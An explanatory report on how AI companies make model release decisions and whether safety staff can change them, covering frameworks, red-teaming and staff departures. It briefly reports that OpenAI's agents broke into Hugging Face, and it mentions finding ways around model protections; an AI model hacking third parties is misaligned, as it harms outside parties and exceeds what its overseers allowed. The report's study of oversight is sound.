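# Have safety staff at AI companies changed launch decisions? The record from GPT-4 to GPT-6.1 Astra

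## Who decides when an AI model is released

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the large AI models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each company employs people who examine a new model for dangers before customers can use it, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Some of these employees run the tests, some build protections, and some advise the company's leaders on whether to release the model. In this report, "safety staff" means all of these employees, and a "launch decision" is a company's choice about whether, when, to whom and with what limits to release a model or feature.

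People who worry about AI disagree over whether safety jobs at AI companies give them any real influence over launch decisions. The disagreement depends on how particular launches are interpreted. To interpret them correctly, readers need to know what happens between the end of training and release, and who has the formal power to stop a release.

### From training to launch

OpenAI sets out much of its release procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers only very large harms, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical knowledge, hacking, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical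 training meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

OpenAI runs automated capability tests on every model that the framework covers. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. If the scores are inconclusive, staff can request slower work, such as laboratory studies or trials with outside experts. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, at its strongest settings, to find out what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI still treats one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to elicit them.

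Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously, often with no fixed script. According to OpenAI's account for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o before its launch and had access to successive versions over several months. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its protections. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company has met its goal of having an internal method that is at least as good as all those outsiders combined at finding ways around its protections on biological and chemical weapons.

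The company then adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter and monitor what users ask, or limit access to vetted customers. If the model might cause harm on its own, the company can restrict its internet access or require a person to approve its actions. OpenAI staff describe the safeguards in a Safeguards Report, with evidence that they work and an estimate of the remaining risk.

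The system card is the public account of a release decision. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing the model. The card normally appears at launch, after the decision has been made, and OpenAI does not have to say in it who disagreed.

Some releases go through only part of the sequence. The framework covers new frontier models, large advances in systems that act on their own, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model. It ordinarily excludes minor updates unless their abilities jump unexpectedly. The public launch is also no longer the only decision point. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and release to customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before the company's own employees start using a model. Outsiders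 may never learn of a refusal at one of these earlier points, because they didn't know that a launch was coming.

### Safety staff and the people around them

Product staff build the features and plan the launch dates. Executives weigh the product against the risk and answer to investors, and the board supervises the executives. Safety staff are formally separate from all of these groups, but the separation has become less clear at the top. When OpenAI's safety head Johannes Heidecke left in 2026, the company placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, who now oversees both research and safety. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. It also makes one executive responsible for both progress on the models and objections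 to them. When someone in such a post holds back a launch, it is only partly a case of safety staff influencing management.

Outside testers know much less than safety staff about what is going on inside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to place assessors there. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that their scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people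 and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now, ordinary safety staff can learn of a planned launch, and of colleagues' doubts about it, in ways that assessors cannot, although assessors do not depend on OpenAI for their careers.

### Who may advise, decide and overrule

In the GPT-4 period, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve risky releases, though some releases got past it or nearly did. OpenAI issued its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and first used it on GPT-4o. According to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the framework created a dedicated team for these risks and a Safety Advisory Group to oversee safety measures.

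Appendix B of the second version, from April 2025, gives all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to release a model and may accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, whose decision is final within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Under the framework, the group's advice should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

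Safety staff at OpenAI advise on releases, but only the board can veto them. When OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of the board, Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that the committee could hold back a release until the model met safety criteria. Appendix B lets the committee demand reports and review decisions, which the board may reverse. The board needs good information to use that power well. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and they can report suspected breaches of the framework, which gives them some means of alerting people above the chief executive.

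OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites concern over the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and over early signs that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI strengthened monitoring throughout development, introduced safeguards earlier, set a tougher standard for scaling up the later rounds of training, and devoted more computing power to studying how its models reason. Glaese said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.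 This is a real constraint, and people below the chief executive may well enforce it day to day, but it applies to training rather than release and lasts only as long as leadership supports it.

The rewrite has so far not changed who has the formal authority to decide. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared the model Critical on 1 September, the company was still applying the existing framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, says that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and refers readers back to Appendix B for the details of who decides. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for that appendix. The advisory group recommends and leadership decides, both on launches and on changes to the framework.

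Anthropic began with firmer promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first issued in September 2023, required specific safeguards for each level of capability. Under the October 2024 version, staff compiled a report on a model after comprehensive testing, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on whether it was safely below the danger thresholds. Employees could report possible breaches of the policy to the same officer. No role in OpenAI's documents comes as close to giving someone responsible for safety a share in the decision itself.

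Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the company's earlier pledge to delay development that might be dangerous. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic will not stop developing a model it classifies as dangerous if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests had become too ambiguous to show whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might find it impossible to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. It replaced "hard commitments" with public goals on which it grades itself and promised a Risk Report every three to six months.

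Anthropic clarified in a later revision, version 3.1, that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. This does little to help staff who want a delay, because when a rival is level or ahead, they can no longer cite a requirement to wait and must persuade the company's leaders that a delay is justified. OpenAI's framework has included a related clause since April 2025. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it says so publicly, the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and it stays more protective than the rival.

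Some checks at Anthropic now lie outside management. Anthropic (2026) records that version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public purpose. The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, finds veto points in version 3.0 for large advances in capability, held by the chief executive, another senior officer, the board and the Trust. He adds that Anthropic can rewrite the text at any time, so he reads it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps the same structure of roadmap, Risk Reports and external review. Ordinary safety researchers supply evidence, give advice and can report violations through channels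 that Anthropic widened in early 2026, but on this reading the vetoes belong to more senior people.

There is less to say about Google DeepMind. Anthropic says that DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, one of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI, lists internal and external oversight among the features that such policies tend to share, but that doesn't establish who may stop a launch. This is too little evidence to conclude that DeepMind's safety staff have a veto, so the cautious assumption is that they advise, like their counterparts at the other two companies.

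### Six ways a launch can end

Since safety staff mostly advise, their influence has to show in what executives do after hearing them. A launch that they examined, or should have examined, can end in six ways:

- **Cancelled.** The company gives up the planned release. A model that it shelves without naming a new date belongs here until the company revives it.
- **Delayed.** The release comes later than the company had planned. This needs evidence of an earlier date, since a long wait may have been the plan all along.
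- **Restricted.** The model goes out to fewer people than planned, or without some of its abilities.
- **Altered by safeguards.** The intended public gets the model, but with refusals, filters or monitoring that safety work added.
- **Unchanged despite objection.** Someone on the safety staff objected before the launch, and the company went ahead as planned.
- **Review skipped.** The company released the model without a review that its own procedure required. A minor update outside the scope of the procedure does not count.

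One launch can fall under several of these headings if, for example, it is delayed, limited to vetted customers and fitted with filters. The headings also don't identify causes, so a delay counts as a launch change whether it came from a safety researcher's memo or a shortage of servers. "Altered by safeguards" is the easiest outcome to find, because system cards routinely list safeguards. By itself, it is also the weakest evidence that safety staff changed a decision, because a company would have built some of those protections anyway to satisfy customers or the law.

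### How far to trust the evidence

Companies make release decisions in private, and the public evidence about those decisions varies in quality. Sworn testimony deserves the most weight, followed by internal documents, statements from named people, anonymous accounts, and inference from the order of events.

A witness under oath can be prosecuted for lying and must answer questions from an opposing lawyer. But lawyers choose questions that help their side, and witnesses may be recalling a meeting from years earlier. The claims in a lawsuit are one party's accusations until testimony or documents support them. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses it of a culture that puts growth before safety.

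Internal documents, such as emails, minutes and test reports, are useful because they were written before anyone knew how the launch would turn out. But they leave out what people only said aloud. They also tend to become public through a litigant or leaker with a purpose, who may have withheld a reply that changes the meaning. Employees who expect outsiders to read a memo one day will write it more carefully, or not write it.

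Anyone who makes a named statement puts their reputation at stake. A former employee may have a grievance or still own shares, and a current one usually needs the company's permission to speak, so a statement that damages the speaker's own interests deserves more weight. System cards and risk reports also count as named statements because the company signs them, though it also chooses their contents. OpenAI's framework allows it to redact or summarise its disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety, while Anthropic's reasons for redacting Risk Reports include legal compliance and privacy. Outside assessors also face limits. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo Research's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish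 what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Anonymous accounts often include details that nobody will give under their own name. Readers cannot tell how close a source was to the decision or why the source talked, and two sources may be repeating the same colleague. The reliability of these accounts depends largely on whether the reporter saw documents and asked the company to respond to the claims.

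When nobody involved has said why a launch date changed, the reason can only be inferred. If a safety team raised an alarm in March and the company moved the launch from April to June, the alarm may well have been the reason, but an unfinished product or a lack of computing power could have caused the same delay.

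## The argument for influencing launches from inside

Safety staff at AI companies mostly advise on launches, but some people think that advice is enough to change what a company releases. The best-known guidance on taking such a job comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives advice on careers tackling large global problems. Its recommendation in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours says some safety jobs at these companies may be among the most useful jobs anywhere, while most of the other jobs mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems.

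Several researchers who hold safety jobs, or who advise others to take them, have gone into more detail. None of them sets out a full argument about launches, but their reasoning adds up to one that depends on five claims:

1. The company will build the model whether or not a worried person joins.
2. Insiders see models and plans that outsiders cannot.
3. Some launch decisions are close enough for an objection to tip them.
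4. The person hired would do more than whoever would otherwise hold the post.
5. The gain is larger than what the person adds to the company's capability and reputation.

### The company will build the model anyway

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in early 2025, defends this claim at length in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks too many AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them, so he rejects the view, common among people who fear AI, that every company would like to slow down and keeps going only because its rivals do. He says that if Anthropic dropped out, the others would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. If everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly, and he thinks the result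 would be bad on balance.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that this may not always have been true. In 2019 the main companies were OpenAI and DeepMind, Anthropic followed in 2021, and the leaders of all three were worried about advanced AI. If one had held back then, the others might have done the same. Karnofsky agreed that a mass withdrawal would have slowed things more then, though still only moderately, and doubted that anyone would have made much use of the extra time. His argument is weaker as a defence of the people who helped start the race than of someone choosing a job now.

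The claim is clearly true for a single applicant, since a large company will train its next model without her. But Karnofsky's reason for it, that rivals will fill any gap, also limits what she could achieve by delaying a launch, because they would fill that gap too. He accepts this, and says that a company that pauses alone while its competitors continue gains little safety and may do a lot of harm. His reasoning therefore supports making a launch safer much more strongly than it supports stopping one.

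### Insiders see more

According to 80,000 Hours, people inside AI companies may have stronger models to study, more computing power, more information and better collaborators. Those who write safety policies can also talk to the colleagues who will have to follow them. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, gave 80,000 Hours an example in 2025. When someone wants Gemini to use a new safety technique, his colleagues know which tests the Gemini team cares about, including some Google hasn't published, and they know to check how often a monitor would flag harmless requests. They can also write the code themselves, and he finds decision-makers agree more readily to something that already exists.

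People inside a company may still be told little. *Ten people on the inside* (2025), an essay by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, is about a few worried researchers at a careless company. One reader replied that the company might wall off its teams from each other, or run its most sensitive project through a small trusted group. Another thought insiders could be left uninformed even without deliberate secrecy, because information travels badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people. Insiders may also become worse judges of what they see. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues tend to believe in the company's decisions, and that newcomers can drift towards their views for social reasons. It advises newcomers to keep friends and sources of ideas outside the company.

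Outsiders can make up part of the difference. Nanda praises Redwood and METR for talking to company staff throughout their research. His manager Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that Redwood had probably done the most useful outside research for his team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) But Redwood still needed people inside DeepMind to take up its ideas. Insiders also tend to hear of a planned launch while there is still time to object.

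### Some launches are close calls

The argument for influencing launches from inside depends on safety staff being able to change launch decisions, and its defenders have offered little direct evidence that they can. The clearest statement comes from Shah, who told Wiblin that before any launch DeepMind tests whether the model will do things like help to write a suicide note or incite violence, and that "if the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model". Shah is in a position to know, but he did not name a launch that bad results had stopped. He was also talking about everyday harms, which can embarrass a company within days. He thinks people concerned about safety put too much weight on pre-launch tests for dangerous abilities, because those abilities grow fairly predictably from one model to the next.

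Nanda told 80,000 Hours how a researcher might influence a close decision. The researcher finds out who the key decision-makers are and earns a reputation as a competent, neutral adviser. This includes telling them when a fear is overblown, so that they listen when something really is worrying. Nanda considers Shah very influential for this reason. Most of DeepMind's safety researchers instead supply evidence and working code to the few senior people who advise decision-makers this way.

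Beth Barnes, who founded METR, is more doubtful. Wiblin told Nanda that, in her view, many technical people join AI companies hoping to influence management's decisions, then find that this requires talking to everyone involved and building a consensus, which is a different skill from the research they spend their days on. Nanda saw some truth in this. He said that going to work at an AI company simply because one cares about safety is "probably better than nothing", but that people do much better with a plan.

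Shlegeris imagines a company that hardly cares about the risk, where ten worried employees have about 3% of the computing power. They have so little influence that their measures must use few resources and make almost no work for anyone else, or the company will undo them. He still thinks that ten such people are "much better than zero" and could substantially reduce the risk. Shah, commenting under the essay, thinks this is much too hopeful. In his experience, "approximately zero useful things" leave other people's work undisturbed, and he puts the group's share of computing power nearer 0.3%. He makes an exception for checking, after the fact, what AI systems have been doing inside the company. Neither man is writing about launches, but delaying a launch disrupts the work of nearly everyone at a company, so a group that has to avoid annoying its colleagues could hardly insist on a delay.

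Written safety policies can give such people more leverage. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, told 80,000 Hours that right after Anthropic adopted the policy, its security team said it couldn't comply without more staff, and got them. He also credits the policy with getting the company to finish its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. Nanda likes DeepMind's equivalent because it creates "managed crises". When Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for hacking ability, people at the company became keen to develop protections before a model reached the dangerous level.

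These examples show staff getting people, money and attention for safety work, which is easier than getting a release postponed. Karnofsky, one of the best-known defenders of working inside AI companies, thinks policies work best when they set targets that are hard but achievable, and he called it unreasonable to expect a company to stop on its own. He said this in July 2025, when part of his job was to think about the next version of Anthropic's policy. Seven months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to delay dangerous development, which was the kind of rule he had argued against.

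### Would the next candidate do the same?

80,000 Hours doesn't put much weight on the common argument that if one person turns down a job at an AI company, someone else will take it. It has mostly heard this as an excuse for doing harmful work. A company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent, in which case a new recruit adds to the total work done instead of displacing somebody. The same reasoning applies to useful work. 80,000 Hours says that safety posts can be very hard to fill, so a good safety researcher who turns one down may leave it empty or leave it to someone worse.

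A safety hire's effect on launches is the difference between her influence and the runner-up's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has a 5% chance of getting a dangerous launch changed and the runner-up would have had a 4% chance. Her taking the job then adds only one percentage point, even if her memo later looks decisive. At a company that attracts people who are worried about AI, the runner-up is probably worried too. One commenter under Shlegeris' essay makes an exception of Anthropic because so many people there would already try to put sensible protections in place that one more adds far less. The same commenter advises most researchers not to leave companies that have very few safety staff.

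At a careless company, the person who would otherwise get the job may not care about the danger at all, so a worried recruit changes the make-up of the staff more than she would at a careful one. But the careless company's leaders are also less likely to listen to her. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that certain people could still achieve a lot there if they know how to get things done in an organisation, make their own opportunities, think independently and don't mind working with people they disagree with on important things, but he expects that many others largely would not. This is awkward for the argument, because a safety researcher is hardest to replace at the companies where her objections are least likely to succeed. Its defenders' best reply is that some people are unusual enough to be worth hiring anywhere, which is probably true but doesn't help the ordinary applicant much.

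### What the company gains from the hire

An AI company benefits from its safety staff too. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers widely regard it as a safety technique, and it has helped companies control their models, but it also made the models more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of such research still reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that people disagree sharply about which research does.

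Safety work also helps a company to recruit. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many of Anthropic's best people are there because they want the company to put effort into safety, and that their talent is part of the reason it can. He means this as a point in Anthropic's favour, but it also means that people's fear of powerful AI is helping Anthropic to build it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked through this objection when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He worried that his move would make people trust Anthropic too much, and wrote the post partly to show how limited his endorsement was. He still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though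 he is less sure than he would like. He also argues that someone can do good work even at a company that does harm overall.

One reader complained that Carlsmith had ignored the option of opposing the companies, for example by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith had partly answered this in the post, where he argues that an AI company can itself help restrain AI development by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But in a footnote he says he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do such things when they would seriously hurt it commercially. Postponing a major launch could easily hurt it that much.

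Almost all of these defenders have a personal stake in the answer. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in the company, and he cofounded the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Carlsmith used to work for that funder, and Nanda and Shah were describing their own employer. Karnofsky and Carlsmith openly discuss their conflicts of interest. Still, these defenders are more reliable on how decisions get made inside the companies than on whether working there is worthwhile.

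### Reasons that have nothing to do with launches

Influence over launches is only a small part of why these people favour working inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' earlier career advice, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards among the advantages. The revised version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024), explains that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs. It no longer lists that advantage and says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, though it can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good there in other ways.

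Those other ways include research on the most advanced models, protecting the models from theft, and gaining experience to use elsewhere later. Karnofsky hopes that Anthropic will develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, push them to compete on responsibility, and tell the world what its models can do. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help decide how Claude should behave. Nanda wants his team to have solutions ready before a danger becomes urgent. A researcher could invent a technique that the whole industry adopts without ever changing a release date, so a company's excellent safety research does not prove that it listens to its safety staff when it schedules a launch.

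### What the record should show if the argument is right

Shah's account of his work indicates where safety staff might have influence. Google has to produce a single version of Gemini that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and a change that makes the model safer can unexpectedly make something else worse. Filters outside the model are much easier to adjust. Shah told Wiblin that outsiders should think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, since they care about safety but can manage only a few improvements at a time.

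If he is right, safety staff will mostly have changed launches by adding filters, refusals and monitoring, or by limiting who could use a model. Delays should be less common and usually last only as long as a particular fix takes, and cancellations should be rare. Staff should also have succeeded more often when they brought a tested fix to a sympathetic executive than when they asked for an open-ended delay.

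Many successes would never reach the press. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that when a safety problem turns into a scramble, the safety team has in some sense already failed, because it should have spotted the problem in testing and had it fixed. A fix made that early may come before anyone has set a launch date, and the company has little reason to announce it. Defenders of working inside would therefore expect the public record to undercount successes and cover disputes more fully.

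That expectation is hard to test, since a company that ignored its safety staff might leave a similar record. But the argument also implies that when safety staff found a serious problem before a launch and had a practical remedy, the company's leaders usually used it, and the cases can contradict this. If leaders repeatedly launched without the remedy, or cut the time that staff needed to look for problems, that would seriously weaken the argument, even if some successes remained hidden.

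## The argument that launch dates win and outsiders must enforce

Many people who doubt that safety staff can change launches have been safety staff themselves. They say an AI company picks a launch date for commercial reasons and fits the safety work into the time that remains. In their view, staff who rely on the company for their pay, shares, information and chips can't hold out for more time, and their presence reassures regulators and attracts recruits. Some critics conclude that worried people should leave these companies or never join them. Others think worried people can stay, as long as someone outside the company can make it act on their concerns.

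### The date comes first

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI researching ways to understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024. That September he testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, he said that OpenAI often starts telling customers when a product will ship before deciding how much safety work to do, in a process "subject to office politics". He also said that a company goal called "maintaining research velocity" made OpenAI reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow its researchers. He blamed the enormous incentive to be seen as the leader in AI. His prepared statement, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous abilities but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor".

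Saunders testified under oath about a company he had worked for, but he did not tie his remark about shipping dates to a particular launch. He worked on long-term research, so his testimony is better evidence of the company's general habits than of any one release decision.

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, told the same hearing that a written safety commitment leaves a lot for managers to settle later, such as who is present for a decision and what they know. A safety team, she said, might help design a product from the beginning or might first see it a couple of weeks before the deadline. She said she was describing the whole industry and had no specific OpenAI incident in mind. But in written evidence that the committee's chairman read out, she said her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

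### What staff stand to lose

Safety work can also be bad for a career. Margaret Mitchell, who worked on the ethics of AI at Google, told the senators that "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". She said that people who specialise in safety therefore rise more slowly and seldom become the leaders who set a company's norms. David Evan Harris, who worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent Meta, had met someone who avoided such teams because they gave him nothing to show at a performance review. Tests for catastrophic risk, which neither witness was describing, raise the same difficulty because their best possible result is that a disaster doesn't happen.

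OpenAI employees also had a more direct reason to keep quiet. Saunders testified, in the hearing Hendrix transcribed, that the company gave every departing employee an agreement not to criticise it. He said employees would lose all their equity if they refused to sign, and that the agreement barred those who signed from revealing it existed. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), Saunders and his former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that millions of dollars were at stake for them.

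The news site Vox exposed these terms in May 2024. Employees had known about the agreement for longer, but those who had signed it could not tell anyone. Within days, OpenAI retreated from the clause on equity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "embarrassed" by the clause and promised to change it, TechRepublic reported. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI had illegally barred staff from airing safety risks. Senator Chuck Grassley cited their complaint in a letter to the company.

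### Four departures from OpenAI

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The company had set up the team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote him as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they reached a breaking point. CNN (2024) reported his complaint that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes lacked the computing power it needed. He criticized the company's priorities but did not describe a launch that he had tried and failed to stop.

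Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives his reason as "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by that August. He said the others had been "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He thought communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what researchers could publish, while people focused on AGI safety were losing influence. He saw November 2023 as the turning point, when the board fired Altman and then took him back, and three directors concerned about safety left. Kokotajlo admitted he had not seen what went on behind the scenes.

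Kokotajlo also said that the plan in 2022 for influencing companies from inside was to test models for long-term risks, get companies to promise what they would do if a model became dangerous, and then use those promises as a template for law. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have turned several such promises into legal duties, and OpenAI opposed it. Kokotajlo called the company's opposition "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan. His complaint is a serious problem for people like Holden Karnofsky who credit voluntary safety policies with giving safety staff more influence, because OpenAI resisted the step that would have made such policies hard to abandon.

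Saunders gave a similar reason for resigning. He had lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves, and he wanted the public and scientists to take part in those decisions.

Miles Brundage left in October 2024 on much friendlier terms. He had advised OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* gives his three main reasons: OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, he wanted to be less biased, and he had already told the company most of what he thought it needed to do. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, and he thought OpenAI's leaders would agree.

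*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) suggests another possible motive. OpenAI had gradually narrowed Brundage's job and moved his economics researchers to a new executive, and it was about to split up the rest of his team. This motive is speculative, and Brundage had shown Altman a draft of his post. OpenAI offered to support his later work with money, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. A former adviser may therefore still need things that only the company can provide.

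### Leaving, or refusing to join

The case for staying away from AI companies starts with the claim that they benefit from having safety staff even if they don't listen to them. Mitchell told the Senate hearing that safety teams are useful to technology companies "so that they can tell senators that they have them", but that the companies usually leave those teams out of critical decisions. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's concern for safety helps it recruit talented people. If safety staff can't change a launch, the company may be benefiting from their reputation and skill while giving them little in return.

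80,000 Hours warns that people who join AI companies may drift towards their colleagues' views, which is another reason not to join. Kokotajlo told Goldman that incentives push employees in the same direction, so it is no surprise when they conclude that humanity would benefit if their own company won the race. Someone who joins intending to object to a dangerous launch might no longer see the danger by the time of the launch.

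The people who left OpenAI offer little support for a general rule against joining, so the case for one has to rest on general reasoning about incentives. Leike told OpenAI's employees in his parting message that he was counting on them to change its culture, and he soon joined Anthropic. Kokotajlo wishes he had left sooner, but he doesn't regret joining and thinks he probably made a positive difference. Brundage advised most people who could work at OpenAI to do so, especially on safety and security. He credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red-teaming programme and driving its first several system cards.

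Resigning is also a weak form of pressure when people do it one at a time. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in November 2023 the vast majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless Altman returned, and he did. They were defending the chief executive against a board that included his safety-minded critics. No comparable group has threatened to leave OpenAI over a launch, and the 14 or so safety researchers in Kokotajlo's count were too few to make the same threat.

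### Staying, with help from outside

Toner told the Senate hearing that she had heard people at several AI companies say something like "please help us slow down". They wanted outside rules they could point to. A safety researcher could then warn her bosses about the consequences of breaching a legal duty, rather than ask them to give up a launch date voluntarily.

A rule enforced by outsiders would also apply to competitors. Steven Adler led safety work on product launches at OpenAI and announced his departure in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported his view that even a company that wanted to develop AGI responsibly would face rivals willing to cut corners to catch up. Brundage adds that companies can't easily verify how careful the others are, so each assumes the worst. Because of these worries, some people propose that companies slow down together, and others ask for regulation.

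Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a narrower request on 4 June 2024. In Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their models and have little obligation to share it. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

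1. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity that someone has already earned.
2. Employees should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Companies should support open criticism, in public if necessary, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. If other channels fail, companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks.

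These principles would make it safer for safety staff to warn someone who has power over a launch, but none of them would give the staff that power. Neel Nanda was one of the signatories, so a person can want outside protection and still defend working at an AI company.

The signatories also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes. Releasing an AI model after hurried tests may not break any law. Toner told the senators that a worried employee has to guess whether her concern counts as, for example, a financial matter that the Securities and Exchange Commission would cover. Saunders wanted the law to protect reports of serious risks even when nobody suspects a crime, and to name an official whom employees could contact. Mitchell said that staff currently have to work this out alone while facing a company with plenty of lawyers.

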